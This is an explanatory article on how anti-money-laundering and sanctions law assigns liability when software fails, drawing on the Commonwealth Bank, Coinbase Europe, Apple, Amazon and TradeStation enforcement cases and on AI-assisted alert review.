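# What anti-money-laundering enforcement shows about liability for autonomous software and AI

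## What anti-money-laundering law requires, and of whom

Money laundering is handling criminal proceeds in ways that hide where the money came from. Anti-money-laundering (AML) law makes this a crime and requires certain businesses to identify their customers, monitor payments and report suspicions. Governments also impose economic sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular people, companies and countries, and compliance departments often handle both jobs with the same software. Banks have run such software for decades. Crypto businesses followed, and programmers then began to publish programs that move money without a company as intermediary. Regulators and courts have had to decide who is liable when a program pays the wrong person or fails to report a suspicious customer. AI systems that act on their own raise the same question, but far fewer cases have addressed it.

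### Three bodies of law

The crime of money laundering applies to everyone. In the United States, sections 1956 and 1957 of title 18 cover laundering, and section 1960 makes it a crime to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, meaning one that accepts value from one person and passes it to another person or place. The Department of Justice prosecutes these crimes, even against quite small operations. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes the case of Mustafa Goklu, who swapped bitcoin and cash for a commission and whose customers included an undercover agent. Goklu argued that paying cash for bitcoin face to face is not money transmitting. In April 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed, held that bitcoin counts as "funds", and upheld his convictions for laundering and unlicensed transmitting.

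The preventive duties are narrower, because they fall only on businesses that a statute or regulation names (regulated firms, for short). The main US statute is the Bank Secrecy Act, passed in 1970 and amended several times since. Congress put the Treasury Secretary in charge of it, and the Secretary delegated the work to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. In a proposed rule of April 2026, FinCEN (2026) counts eleven kinds of covered business, including banks, casinos, securities brokers, dealers in precious metals and "money services businesses", a category that includes money transmitters and therefore most crypto exchanges. At the start of 2021, Congress also extended the Act to services involving "value that substitutes for currency" (Congressional Research Service, *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)*, 2026).

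A regulated firm must identify its customers, monitor their transactions, report suspicious ones to the authorities, and keep records. For a business customer, it must also identify the people who own or control the business. FinCEN is still adjusting the details of this requirement. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) covers a November proposal on, among other things, how often firms must collect that information. When a firm has reason to suspect crime, it must file a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR), and it may not disclose that it has done so. It may still discuss the underlying transactions with the customer, as US agencies restated in a September 2026 statement that the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises in *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN received almost 28 million filings in fiscal year 2024,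 including routine reports of large cash transactions, by the Congressional Research Service's count.

Each firm must also run an AML programme to make sure it meets these duties. Since 1992 the statute has listed four parts, known in the trade as the "four pillars": internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training, and an independent audit. Customer due diligence, which FinCEN added by rule in 2016, is sometimes called the fifth pillar. The 2021 amendments require persons in the United States, within reach of US regulators, to carry out the duty to establish, maintain and enforce the programme. A bank can buy a monitoring system from a vendor, but the software cannot take over this duty because it is not a person.

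Sanctions serve foreign policy and national security, and they bind far more people than the preventive duties do. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), also part of the Treasury, administers the US programmes. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), these bind every US citizen and permanent resident anywhere in the world, everyone inside the country, and every US company with its foreign branches, so they apply to a corner shop as well as a bank. OFAC's principal list names thousands of people and entities and identifies some property, such as ships and aircraft. US persons must generally refuse to deal with anyone on the list and must freeze any of that person's property they hold. Under what OFAC calls the 50 Percent Rule, the same treatment applies to any entity at least half owned by blocked persons, even if the entity itself is not on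 any list.

Sanctions screening means checking customers and payments against sanctions lists. OFAC describes it as the most common control organisations use, and says they typically run it through software. When the software raises an alert, the firm has to work out whether the match is real and then block the funds, reject the payment or let it through. It must report a block or a rejection to OFAC within ten business days.

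### The standard-setter and the other national authorities

Much of the preventive regime is similar across countries because they implement, through their own laws, a standard written by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. FATF adopted the current version of this standard, its Recommendations, in February 2012 and last amended it in June 2026 (FATF 2012). It extended the standard to crypto-assets in October 2018 and, in June 2019, added a note on how to apply it to crypto businesses.

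FATF puts pressure on governments by reviewing them and publicly listing those that fall short, but it cannot fine a bank. *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, reports that after FATF's October 2026 meeting there were 18 countries on the "grey list" for closer monitoring and three on the "black list" (North Korea, Iran and Myanmar). At the same meeting, FATF launched special reviews of places with significant crypto activity, with first results due in June 2027. In July 2026, it had said that many jurisdictions had yet to turn their legal frameworks for crypto businesses into effective supervision and enforcement.

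European countries share the FATF texts as a starting point, and the Council of Europe's *AML/CFT standards* page lists them first. The European Union makes the laws, and national supervisors such as the Central Bank of Ireland do most of the enforcement. A new EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt is due to start directly supervising some of the riskiest firms in 2028. EU governments adopt sanctions jointly and enforce them nationally. In Britain, a Treasury office handles financial sanctions, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises firms' AML controls. In Australia, a single agency, AUSTRAC, both receives the reports and takes banks to court.

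### Three standards of fault

How much someone must have known, or how careless they must have been, depends on which body of law applies.

Civil liability for breaching US sanctions is strict, meaning it requires no proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness. OFAC can hold a US person liable "even without having knowledge or reason to know" that the dealing was prohibited. OFAC considers fault later, when it decides how to respond to the breach. It may treat a sound compliance programme or prompt corrective action as mitigation, and it can close a case without a penalty.

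The test for the preventive duties is whether the firm had a programme "reasonably designed" to do its job. The US rule for money transmitters already uses that phrase, and FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would apply it across the covered industries. A firm can pass this test and still miss some illicit payments. FinCEN accepts that no firm can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Under the proposal, once a bank has properly established its programme, bank regulators could bring certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in running it, according to FinCEN's own summary (2026). The proposal was still not final in late October 2026. If it is adopted, a monitoring system that lets some bad payments through will be even less of a legal problem for a bank than it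 is now, provided the bank can show that it made sensible choices about where to focus its effort.

FinCEN's big penalties tend to involve wilful violations, not just weak programme design. In March 2026 it fined the broker Canaccord Genuity $80 million for wilful violations, after finding that the firm's AML programme had too few resources for the risks of its business. In August it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, also for wilful violations, which is FinCEN's largest penalty against a broker-dealer.

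In criminal cases, prosecutors must prove a state of mind. In a criminal sanctions case the government must typically establish a wilful or knowing violation, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, a guide for practitioners. In an ordinary laundering case it must show that the defendant knew the money came from crime. A programme failure can also be a crime if it is wilful. EagleBank, a US bank, agreed in June 2026 to pay about $9.7 million under a non-prosecution agreement. Favoured clients had been running a cheque fraud, and according to the Justice Department, two senior executives repeatedly overrode compliance staff who tried to close the clients' accounts.

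The three standards are easiest to compare on a single payment. Suppose a small money transmitter in Ohio runs a program that sends customers' transfers every night. One night it sends $4,000 to a man whom OFAC added to its list that afternoon. The company's copy of the list updates once a week, and no employee saw the payment.

The company has violated sanctions law, even though no human chose the payment and the program ran exactly as its programmers intended. A better copy of the list would not have fully protected the company, since the money might have gone to an unlisted company that the man half owned. The weekly update affects only the size of the penalty, if OFAC imposes one.

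Under the preventive rules, the single payment is weak evidence of a violation. FinCEN would ask whether the company had identified its customer, whether its monitoring suited the business, and whether anything about the transfer should have prompted a SAR. A monitoring system that nobody had tested for three years would weigh much more heavily against the company than one missed transfer. The quality of the software can therefore determine whether a regulated firm has broken its AML duties, whereas in a civil sanctions case it affects only the consequences of a violation.

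Nobody has committed a crime on these facts. But if an engineer had known that the man was on the list and told the program to skip his check because he was a good customer, a prosecutor could charge the engineer and possibly the company, which can be held criminally liable for its employee's crime. A laundering charge would usually also require proof that the money came from crime. The program could not be prosecuted, because it has no knowledge in the sense that criminal law requires.

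All three analyses took it for granted that there was a company. Crypto-assets made it possible to drop that assumption.

### The vocabulary of crypto

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together, so no operator can alter it alone. Anyone can usually read it, but the entries show addresses (strings of characters) instead of names, so an investigator can follow the money without knowing whose it is.

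A wallet is the software or device that holds the secret keys used to authorise transfers. It is "hosted" if a company keeps the keys for its customers and "unhosted" if the owners keep their own. Custody means holding keys that can move another person's crypto-assets. An exchange with hosted wallets has custody, much as a bank has deposits, and can refuse or freeze a transfer, which the maker of an unhosted wallet generally can't do.

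A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when someone calls it, for example by sending it one crypto-asset to receive another. Some smart contracts have an administrator who can pause or replace them. Others are immutable, meaning that nobody, including the people who wrote them, can change or stop them.

A mixer is a service or program that pools crypto payments so that deposits and withdrawals are hard to link. Privacy on a public ledger is a lawful reason to want one, but mixers can also be used to launder money. Some mixers have an operator who takes custody of the coins, while others consist of smart contracts.

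Decentralised finance (DeFi) is trading, lending and other financial services carried out by smart contracts. A lending contract can adjust its interest rate by formula and automatically sell a borrower's collateral if it loses too much value. Users had deposited about $86.6 billion in such services by May 2026, according to FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance* (2026). Most users reach these services through an ordinary website or app, and the people running it may have no connection to the underlying contracts.

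### Why payments met autonomous software early

American banks have cleared payroll and bills in automated batches since the 1970s, so software was moving money without a human decision on each payment long before autonomous agents became a concern. This caused little legal difficulty because lawmakers had placed the preventive duties on intermediaries, and every automated payment still passed through one. If a bank's computer did something wrong, the bank could be held responsible, and it had a licence to lose and money to pay the fine.

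Smart contracts can do an intermediary's work without an intermediary. FATF says its standards do not apply to software but do apply to any person with "control or sufficient influence" over a DeFi service. To find such a person, it suggests checking whether anyone profits from the service or can set or change its parameters. A service that nobody controls falls outside the standards. Governments have barely begun to apply this distinction, though it is clear in principle. Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's 2026 survey, 132 had not identified any DeFi service in their territory to which the standards applied, and only two had licensed or registered any.

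Responsibility for a program therefore depends on who controlled it, who knew what it was being used for, who profited from it, and who could have stopped the harm in time. Control here means the practical power to change, stop or direct what the software did. In a bank, the answer to all four questions tends to be the bank. Once software runs on its own, the answers differ. A developer may know that thieves are using a contract and be unable to stop it, and an investor may collect fees from it while knowing almost nothing about its users.

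## Software that failed to report: Commonwealth Bank and Coinbase Europe

Even when a single company runs the software, it can be hard to say what that company knew. Part of AML law depends on what people at the firm know or suspect, but when monitoring software breaks, the firm usually doesn't know what it has missed. AUSTRAC in Australia and the Central Bank of Ireland have each dealt with a large firm whose programs had quietly stopped doing part of the monitoring.

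### From alert to report

Regulated firms file two main kinds of report. One is the threshold report, which a firm must file when a transaction is large enough. A US bank must tell FinCEN within 15 days about a cash transaction above $10,000, and an Australian bank must tell AUSTRAC within ten business days about one of A$10,000 or more. These reports don't require anyone to suspect wrongdoing, so a program can find the transactions, fill in the forms and send them.

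A SAR, called a suspicious matter report in Australia and a suspicious transaction report in Ireland, takes more work. The firm first writes scenarios, rules that describe patterns worth checking, such as a run of cash deposits just under the reporting threshold or a transfer to a crypto address with links to ransomware. Monitoring software compares transactions with the scenarios and raises an alert when it finds a match. Staff can also raise alerts by hand. An analyst reads the alert alongside the customer's history and either closes it or passes it to someone senior, who decides whether the firm has to report.

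Under FinCEN's rule for banks, that person decides whether the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money, that the customer arranged it to evade the reporting rules, or that it has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. For most money transmitters the threshold is $2,000. "Knows" and "suspects" refer to what somebody at the bank actually thinks. "Has reason to suspect" also covers a bank whose staff suspected nothing but had facts that should have made them suspicious.

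A US bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Under the manual that US bank examiners use, this period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the software issues an alert. Australian firms have three business days from forming a suspicion, and Irish firms must report without delay.

The firm must not tip off the customer about the report, though Morrison Foerster explains that a US bank may ask where money came from or mention that an account restriction may relate to suspected fraud. A US statute also protects the firm and its staff if the customer sues them over the report. Because reports are secret, no customer complains when the bank fails to file one. A fault in the reporting software can therefore last for years unless the firm or its regulator looks for it.

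### Commonwealth Bank and transaction code 5000

Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's biggest banks, began installing "intelligent deposit machines" in May 2012. The machines counted cash and credited it at once, so a depositor could send the money abroad immediately. People could deposit anonymously, at any hour, with no limit on the amount. By May 2017 there were 805 machines, taking in about A$1.7 billion a month.

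The bank had written a program to report large cash deposits and had tested it at launch. The statement of agreed facts attached to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) describes what went wrong afterwards. The program searched for the only two transaction codes that the machines then used for cash. In June 2012 the bank noticed that some cash deposits were producing an error message on its customer website. To remove the message, it gave certain deposits a third code, 5000, that November, but nobody added the new code to the reporting program's search.

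The program kept reporting the deposits that carried the old codes. Over nearly three years it missed 53,506 deposits of A$10,000 or more, worth A$624.7 million. These were about 95% of the reportable deposits made through the machines. But the bank filed some 2.3 million threshold reports across its whole business in the same period, and the missing reports equalled only 2.3% of that total, which may be why nobody spotted the gap.

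AUSTRAC discovered the failure more or less by chance. In August 2015 the bank filed a SAR that mentioned two large machine deposits. AUSTRAC could not find the two matching threshold reports and asked the bank about them. The bank found the cause, corrected the search and filed all the missing reports within about six weeks. Of these, 1,656 concerned money laundering syndicates that the federal police were investigating or prosecuting, or accounts linked to those investigations.

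A second fault began in October 2012, when the bank merged data from two systems and the merge left one field blank on 778,370 accounts. The field showed whether an account was personal or commercial, and many of the monitoring rules depended on it. For some or all of the next three years, the software did not raise alerts on those accounts as it should have, and nobody knows how many transactions went unmonitored. The bank found the error itself in June 2014 and fixed the code by September, but did not restore full monitoring to every affected account until October 2015.

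An Australian firm has to file a SAR only once it forms a suspicion, and without alerts the bank had very little chance of forming one, so AUSTRAC could not easily say which reports were missing. For this second fault, the bank instead admitted breaking its duty to follow its own monitoring programme, a duty that applies whether or not anyone suspects anything.

People caused most of the remaining breaches. The bank filed 149 SARs late or never. In 40 of these cases, the monitoring team had noticed suspicious behaviour but followed an internal policy against reporting a customer again for similar activity within three months. In another 98, police had already contacted the bank, and staff wrongly believed that they did not need to report what the police had told them or asked about. The bank also admitted that it had failed to monitor 80 customers properly, and had failed 14 times to assess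 the machines' risks or to introduce controls, chiefly deposit limits. In July 2016 it had rated the machines' remaining risk as low, reasoning that its monitoring programme covered them, although nine months earlier it had still been repairing the three-year gap in that programme.

AUSTRAC sued in August 2017. The two sides agreed on a penalty of A$700 million, which AUSTRAC said would be the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate history if the court approved it. Justice Yates approved it on 20 June 2018. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment, *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018), the parties attributed A$125 million to the late threshold reports and A$100 million to the unmonitored accounts, so the two software faults account for a little under a third of the penalty. The other A$475 million was for the machines'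 missing risk controls, the SARs and the poor checks on customers.

Justice Yates accepted that the bank had broken none of these rules deliberately, but still called the breaches serious because police and AUSTRAC had lost intelligence they were entitled to. The penalty was small compared with the statutory maximum. Each late threshold report carried a maximum penalty of between A$11 million and A$18 million, or more than A$500 billion for all 53,506 reports. The parties asked for a single penalty for all the late reports because one mistake had caused them.

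### Coinbase Europe's five scenarios

Coinbase Europe, an Irish subsidiary of the American crypto exchange Coinbase, relied on a sister company in the United States, Coinbase Inc., to run its monitoring software. The software applied 21 scenarios, five of which compared the blockchain addresses in a transaction with lists of addresses suspected of links to high-risk activity. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), three configuration errors dating from October 2020 caused those five to miss matches. Banking Dive reported that one error made the program overlook wallet addresses containing special characters such as "&".

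Irish AML law began to apply to Coinbase Europe on 23 April 2021. Between then and 29 April 2022, the five scenarios failed to screen 30,442,437 transactions properly. These transactions were worth about €176 billion and made up about 31% of the firm's total in that period. The other 16 scenarios worked as designed.

Coinbase said it fixed the errors within two to three weeks of detecting them (Insurance Journal, *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures*, 2025), and the dates in the settlement notice support this. But correcting the code only helped with future transactions. The company still had to rescreen the old ones with the corrected scenarios and have people review the results. In June 2022 the group decided to deal with other regulatory problems at Coinbase Inc. first. The rescreening finished that August and flagged 184,790 transactions for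 review. The review did not begin until May 2023 and ended in March 2025.

The review led to 2,708 SARs covering transactions worth just over €13 million. Some reached the authorities more than three years after the transaction. The software had flagged possible links to ransomware, scams, drugs and child sexual abuse material, among other things, although the Central Bank could not say whether any of the transactions involved a crime. The fine did not depend on how much suspicious activity the fault had hidden. A defender of Coinbase could fairly argue that the fault hid very little, since the review led to roughly one report for every 11,000 transactions that the scenarios had missed.

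Much of the settlement notice covers who knew about the coding errors and when. Coinbase Inc. discovered the first error in August 2021 and the other two in April 2022, but did not tell Coinbase Europe either time. Coinbase Europe obtained its registration as a crypto business in Ireland in December 2022. It had told the Central Bank about a backlog of alerts, which it attributed to rapid growth, but could not mention the coding errors because it did not know about them. In February 2023 Coinbase Inc. sent it a request with a detailed description of the problem attached, and Coinbase Europe did not follow up. By May some of Coinbase Europe's senior managers were in a group chat where colleagues worried about how the Central Bank and other regulators would react to delays in the review. Coinbase Europe's board learned of the problem on 27 October 2023, and the Central Bank learned of it on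 21 November.

In November 2025 the Central Bank announced a fine of €21,464,734, subject to the High Court's confirmation. It had rated the breaches seven out of ten for severity, so it set a base figure of €29.2 million, which was 7% of the firm's average annual turnover of about €417 million. It added 5% to that figure because the firm had been so slow to come forward, bringing the total to €30.7 million, and then took off 30% for settling.

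### Why the firms answered for the code

Both companies admitted their breaches, so neither case contains a ruling on whether a firm can blame its software. The argument would have been weak. The Australian statute requires the bank to deliver threshold reports on time, whether a clerk or a program is responsible for the failure. The Irish case was harder because a different company had built and run the software. The Central Bank accepted that Coinbase Europe could outsource its monitoring, but held that the firm remained responsible for the result and had to supervise the work. It called the firm's conduct negligent even though Coinbase Europe had not written the faulty code and, for most of the time, had not known about the fault.

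What the regulators held against the firms was mostly what happened around the errors.

| Fault | Began | Found | Code corrected | Clean-up finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank, missing code | Nov 2012 | Aug 2015, after AUSTRAC asked | Sept 2015 | Sept 2015 |
| Commonwealth Bank, blank field | Oct 2012 | June 2014 | Sept 2014 | Oct 2015 |
| Coinbase Europe, three errors | Oct 2020 | Aug 2021 and Apr 2022 | Sept 2021 and Apr 2022 | Mar 2025 |

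Commonwealth Bank's missing code was a testing problem. The bank checked the program at launch, then changed the data going into it without checking again. A monthly comparison of large machine deposits with reports filed would have exposed the 95% shortfall almost immediately. The agreed facts attribute the failure to a lack of risk management, assurance and oversight that lasted close to three years. Under Irish guidance, which the Central Bank quoted against Coinbase Europe, firms should regularly review and test the rules, scenarios and thresholds in an automated system. An outside reviewer found Coinbase's second and third errors by doing this, about 18 months after the scenarios went live.

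Coinbase's main problem was slow clean-up. The Central Bank dated the failure to monitor from April 2021 to March 2025, although the scenarios had been working properly since April 2022. For nearly three of those four years, the failure was that people had not yet reviewed the alerts. Monitoring therefore includes human review, and a firm can remain in breach for years even if it repairs its code in three weeks.

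Oddly, the Irish penalty calculation seems to offer little reward for reporting a fault early. The Central Bank found no mitigating factors, so Coinbase Europe got no reduction for detecting the errors itself or fixing the code quickly, and its delay in telling the regulator added only about €1.5 million. Settling reduced the penalty by €9.2 million, which gives a firm that finds a similar fault a stronger incentive to settle than to report early.

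### When a model does the suspecting

Firms increasingly want AI to do the analysts' work as well as the screening, and US rules may soon make that easier. When Congress amended the Bank Secrecy Act in 2021, it complained that the existing regime contemplated "aging, decades-old technology" instead of the systems that most firms now run. FinCEN (2026) cites this complaint in its April proposal on AML programmes. According to the accounting firm BDO (2026), the proposal would make a documented risk assessment part of the rule and expect firms to spend less effort on low-risk customers. It would also limit enforcement, depending on whether a failure is "significant or systemic". Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026) reported that in June two House Republicans, French Hill and Warren Davidson, urged FinCEN to adopt a final rule that fully empowers firms to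 use AI throughout their programmes. Firms would have about a year to comply with a final rule.

Both software failures would probably count as systemic under that enforcement standard because of their reach, however small the mistake in the code. Commonwealth Bank's missing code sounds like the isolated, technical defect that the proposal is meant to forgive, but it left almost every large deposit made through a high-risk channel unreported for three years. Coinbase's errors affected nearly a third of its transactions. A similar fault that a firm caught within a month would probably not count as systemic.

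The deeper problem with AI reviewers is that the duty to file a SAR depends on somebody suspecting something. At Commonwealth Bank the software raised alerts, and senior analysts had the job of "forming suspicions". Suppose a bank has a model read every alert, close those it rates harmless and pass the rest to staff. The model closes an alert about a customer who is laundering drug money. No employee has seen the alert, so none knows or suspects anything, and the bank could try to argue that it had nothing to report.

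In the United States this argument should usually fail, because "has reason to suspect" does not depend on anyone's actual thoughts. A bank has reason to suspect if it holds facts that a competent analyst would find suspicious. The Australian wording gives a bank more room, since the three days run from when it forms a suspicion. But a regulator can instead pursue a failure to monitor, which requires no suspicion, as AUSTRAC did over 778,370 Commonwealth Bank accounts. Similarly, none of the three breaches that Coinbase Europe admitted in the Irish case was a breach of the reporting duty itself.

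Coinbase Europe also suggests how a regulator would treat warnings that a model produced and nobody read. The document arrived in February 2023 as an attachment to a routine request, and nobody appears to have understood it. The Central Bank still counted from that date, because the firm should have known from then on. A low-confidence flag in a model's log is similar to an unread attachment. A firm that automated in the hope of knowing less would be taking a serious risk, particularly since FinCEN treats reckless disregard and wilful blindness as enough for a wilful civil violation.

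The objection is stronger for deadlines. US examiners count the 30 days for filing a report from when a review finds activity suspicious, a rule that made sense when software flagged transactions and a person reviewed them. If a model does both within a second, the 30 days could start when the model reaches its conclusion or when a person first reads it, and a firm with a slow queue would much prefer the later date. FinCEN could settle this with a sentence of guidance. Leaving it open would encourage firms to let finished model reviews sit in a queue, which is close to what Coinbase did with its 184,790 transactions.

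Those transactions are also the best argument for using AI here. Human review took 22 months once it started, and some alerts at Commonwealth Bank waited months for review. A capable model could have done a first pass through Coinbase's whole queue in days. A regulator that required a human to read every alert would prolong the delays it fines firms for.

However, a model can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Commonwealth Bank's three-month policy was a misreading of the law that staff applied by hand, and it led to 40 missed or late reports among the customers AUSTRAC examined. The same misreading in a model's instructions would apply to every customer from the first night, and the bank's figures would look better because there would be fewer outstanding alerts and fewer duplicate reports. To catch this, a firm would need people to review from scratch a sample of the alerts the model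 closed. It would need to repeat the review after every update to the model and every change to the data it receives, even the addition of a new transaction code.

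## Sanctions screening errors: Apple and Amazon

Coinbase Europe paid a fine for poor transaction monitoring, whether or not any particular transaction involved a crime. In a sanctions case, OFAC only has to show that a prohibited transaction took place, so a faulty screening filter can affect the size of the penalty but not whether the company is liable.

### How a filter misses a name

A screening filter scores how closely a customer's name matches each name on the sanctions list. The list also gives aliases, addresses and often registration numbers. The filter alerts an employee to check any pair that scores above a set threshold. Many alerts are false positives, for example when an innocent customer has a common name. Raising the threshold removes some of them, but the filter then misses more listed people whose names are spelled differently from the list's version.

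One simple scoring method counts the fewest single-character changes that turn one name into the other, then divides by the length of the longer name to get the share that differs. "Krimea" is one change away from "Crimea", so the two are 83% alike. The method works badly when names differ in ways a person would ignore. In Slovenia "d.o.o." means a limited company, and a Slovenian would read "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." as the same name. If a program treats capitals and full stops like any other character, the two names are six changes apart and only 40% alike, and "SIS Inc" scores the same against "SIS d.o.o.". Lowering the threshold to 40% would give staff far too many alerts to review. Putting both names into capitals and deleting the punctuation first would raise the score to 100% with little extra work.

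US sanctions rules do not generally require companies to use screening software, but companies screen because they have no other practical way to avoid prohibited transactions. A company that screens nobody has broken no rule if none of its customers are on a sanctions list.

### Apple and SIS d.o.o.

SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company, signed up as an App Store developer in 2008. On 24 February 2015 OFAC listed SIS and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, under the Kingpin Act, which targets foreign drug traffickers. Apple screened its developers against the new entries the same day and found no match. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) describes two separate screening failures.

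Apple's screening tool failed to match "SIS DOO" in the company's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list, which Apple later blamed on the difference in capitals. Apple also had SIS's address, which matched the one OFAC had published. It missed Stjepanovic as well, because it had recorded his full name as an "account administrator" and screened only the people recorded as "developers".

Apple therefore kept selling SIS's apps and sending the money to Slovenia every month. That April it let SIS transfer some of the apps to a company less than two months old. In September SIS transferred the rest to another company, whose owner took over the SIS account and replaced its bank details with his own. No Apple employee reviewed either transfer. In February 2017 an improved version of the tool flagged SIS, and Apple's finance team immediately stopped paying that account, but for months Apple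 kept paying the company that had received the first batch of apps.

Apple made 47 payments for the blocked apps while SIS was on the list, and over 54 months it collected $1,152,868 from customers who downloaded them. US companies could not deal in SIS's property from the day it was listed, and Apple had done so, so its explanation about capital letters had no bearing on whether it had broken the law. Apple settled, so no court ruled on this, and OFAC referred throughout to "apparent violations".

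### How OFAC sets the penalty

OFAC sets a base penalty according to whether the company reported its own violation and whether the case is "egregious". Under OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017), whether a case is egregious depends mostly on whether the conduct was wilful or reckless and whether managers knew about it. The maximum civil penalty under most US sanctions programmes is now $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026), a blog post written by Anthropic's Claude.

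Take the Ohio money transmitter whose program sent $4,000 to a man OFAC had listed that afternoon. Its base penalty would be one of these:

| | Company disclosed it | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction: $2,000 | Amount from a fixed schedule: $10,000 |
| Egregious | Half the maximum: $188,850 | The maximum: $377,700 |

OFAC then adjusts the base penalty for aggravating and mitigating factors. In September 2026 it moved its penalty procedures into a new part of its regulations. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the change recorded existing practice.

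Apple's statutory maximum penalty was $74,331,860. Because Apple had disclosed the violations and OFAC called the case non-egregious, the base penalty was $576,434, half of the $1,152,868 transaction value. If OFAC had called the case egregious, the base penalty would have been about $37 million.

OFAC counted the length of the failure and its several points of breakdown against Apple, saying they showed "reckless disregard" for sanctions. It also held against the company its size and experience, the benefit to SIS, whose main business seems to have been the App Store, and the slow response after February 2017. In Apple's favour, it counted a clean record over the previous five years, prompt answers to OFAC's questions, and the small size of the payments compared with Apple's annual business. OFAC reduced the base by 19%, to $466,912, but did not publish how much weight it gave each factor.

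So fault greatly affected the settlement amount, though OFAC applied its own categories loosely. Recklessness is one of the main factors that make a case egregious, yet OFAC found that Apple had shown reckless disregard and still called the case non-egregious. Apple and OFAC may have negotiated that label as part of the settlement.

The effect of disclosure on a penalty is easier to calculate. In February 2026 IMG Academy, a Florida sports school, settled 89 apparent violations of the same drug-trafficking sanctions, which arose from tuition and other payments involving two sanctioned people. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) explains that the case was also non-egregious, but the school had not come forward. Its base penalty was therefore the full schedule amount of $1.72 million, which it paid without reduction.

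### Amazon and TradeStation

Amazon's filter had worse gaps than Apple's. According to OFAC (2020), between 2011 and 2018 the filter let through an order to "Yalta, Krimea", orders for delivery to Iranian embassies, and several hundred orders in which a listed person's name and address were spelled correctly. Amazon also broke the law by reporting late. OFAC had allowed companies to wind down business in Crimea if they reported the transactions on time. Amazon reported 245 on time and another 362 long after the deadline, so those 362 lost their authorization and became violations.

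The goods were mostly cheap and worth about $269,000 in total. The statutory maximum penalty was more than $1 billion because it applies to each violation, however small the order. Amazon had disclosed the violations and OFAC called them non-egregious, so the base penalty was $134,523, which Amazon paid.

TradeStation, a Florida online broker, settled in March 2026 over a failure of its geo-blocking, which refuses connections from internet addresses in sanctioned places. Its name screening was running every day. OFAC (2026) traces the failure to a series of small mistakes. In 2018 TradeStation introduced new mobile software that passed logins through a server in the United States, so one of its two location checks began testing the server's address instead of the customer's. In June 2021 an employee switched off the other check, a firewall, to install an update and forgot to switch it back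 on.

TradeStation had a tool to test the blocks by simulating visits from sanctioned countries, but its internet providers stopped those visits before they arrived. It dropped the tool that November and did not replace it. It also paid for a daily email listing blocked login attempts. An employee let the subscription lapse in September 2021, the emails stopped, and nobody in sanctions compliance followed up for more than eight months. As at Commonwealth Bank, a broken control looked to staff like a period with nothing to report.

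Over almost a year, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades worth $4,442,645, which earned TradeStation less than $2,000. The company disclosed the trades. OFAC halved the base penalty of $2,221,322 to $1,110,661, citing the company's quick repairs among other factors.

The penalty reductions in the three settlements are hard to reconcile with OFAC's descriptions of fault. OFAC accused Amazon of failing to take due care, Apple of reckless disregard, and TradeStation of failing to show even minimal care a few months after OFAC had warned it about its geo-blocking. Yet Amazon got no reduction from the base penalty, Apple got 19% and TradeStation got 50%. Other factors differed, and three negotiated settlements are a small sample, but a company would struggle to tell from them how much being careful reduces the penalty for a violation it has disclosed.

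### Is strict liability fair?

Strict liability makes sense partly because only the company can see the error. OFAC could not have known from outside that Apple's tool mishandled a company name or that TradeStation's firewall was off. If OFAC had to prove carelessness, a company that found an old payment to a listed person could decide that it had been careful enough and say nothing. Under strict liability, the company knows that the payment was a violation and that disclosing it will cut the base penalty by at least half. OFAC presented this discount as an incentive when it adopted its guidelines in 2009.

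The rule also makes companies pay for some of the risks of automation. Apple presumably saved money by letting developers transfer apps to one another without human review, so it seems reasonable that it should also bear the cost of dishonest transfers.

One objection is that even a careful company would commit some violations, such as selling to an unlisted business that a listed person secretly half owns. Arnold & Porter's *The US Government Increases Pressure* (2019) points out that, on the day of the Apple settlement, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the government itself had trouble working out who owned its contractors. Apple had both the address and the owner's name, so it is a poor example of a blameless company, as are Amazon and TradeStation.

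OFAC also brings few public cases. It announced 14 penalties and settlements in 2025, by Chambers' count, and Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* attributes about 81% of that year's $265 million total to a single case, against the venture capital firm GVA Capital. A company that did everything right probably has little to fear in practice, but that depends on OFAC's restraint. Even a warning can count against a company later. OFAC treated the letter it sent TradeStation in 2021 as an aggravating factor in its 2026 case against the company.

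Over-blocking worries me less as a legal puzzle than as a cost that falls on people outside the settlement.

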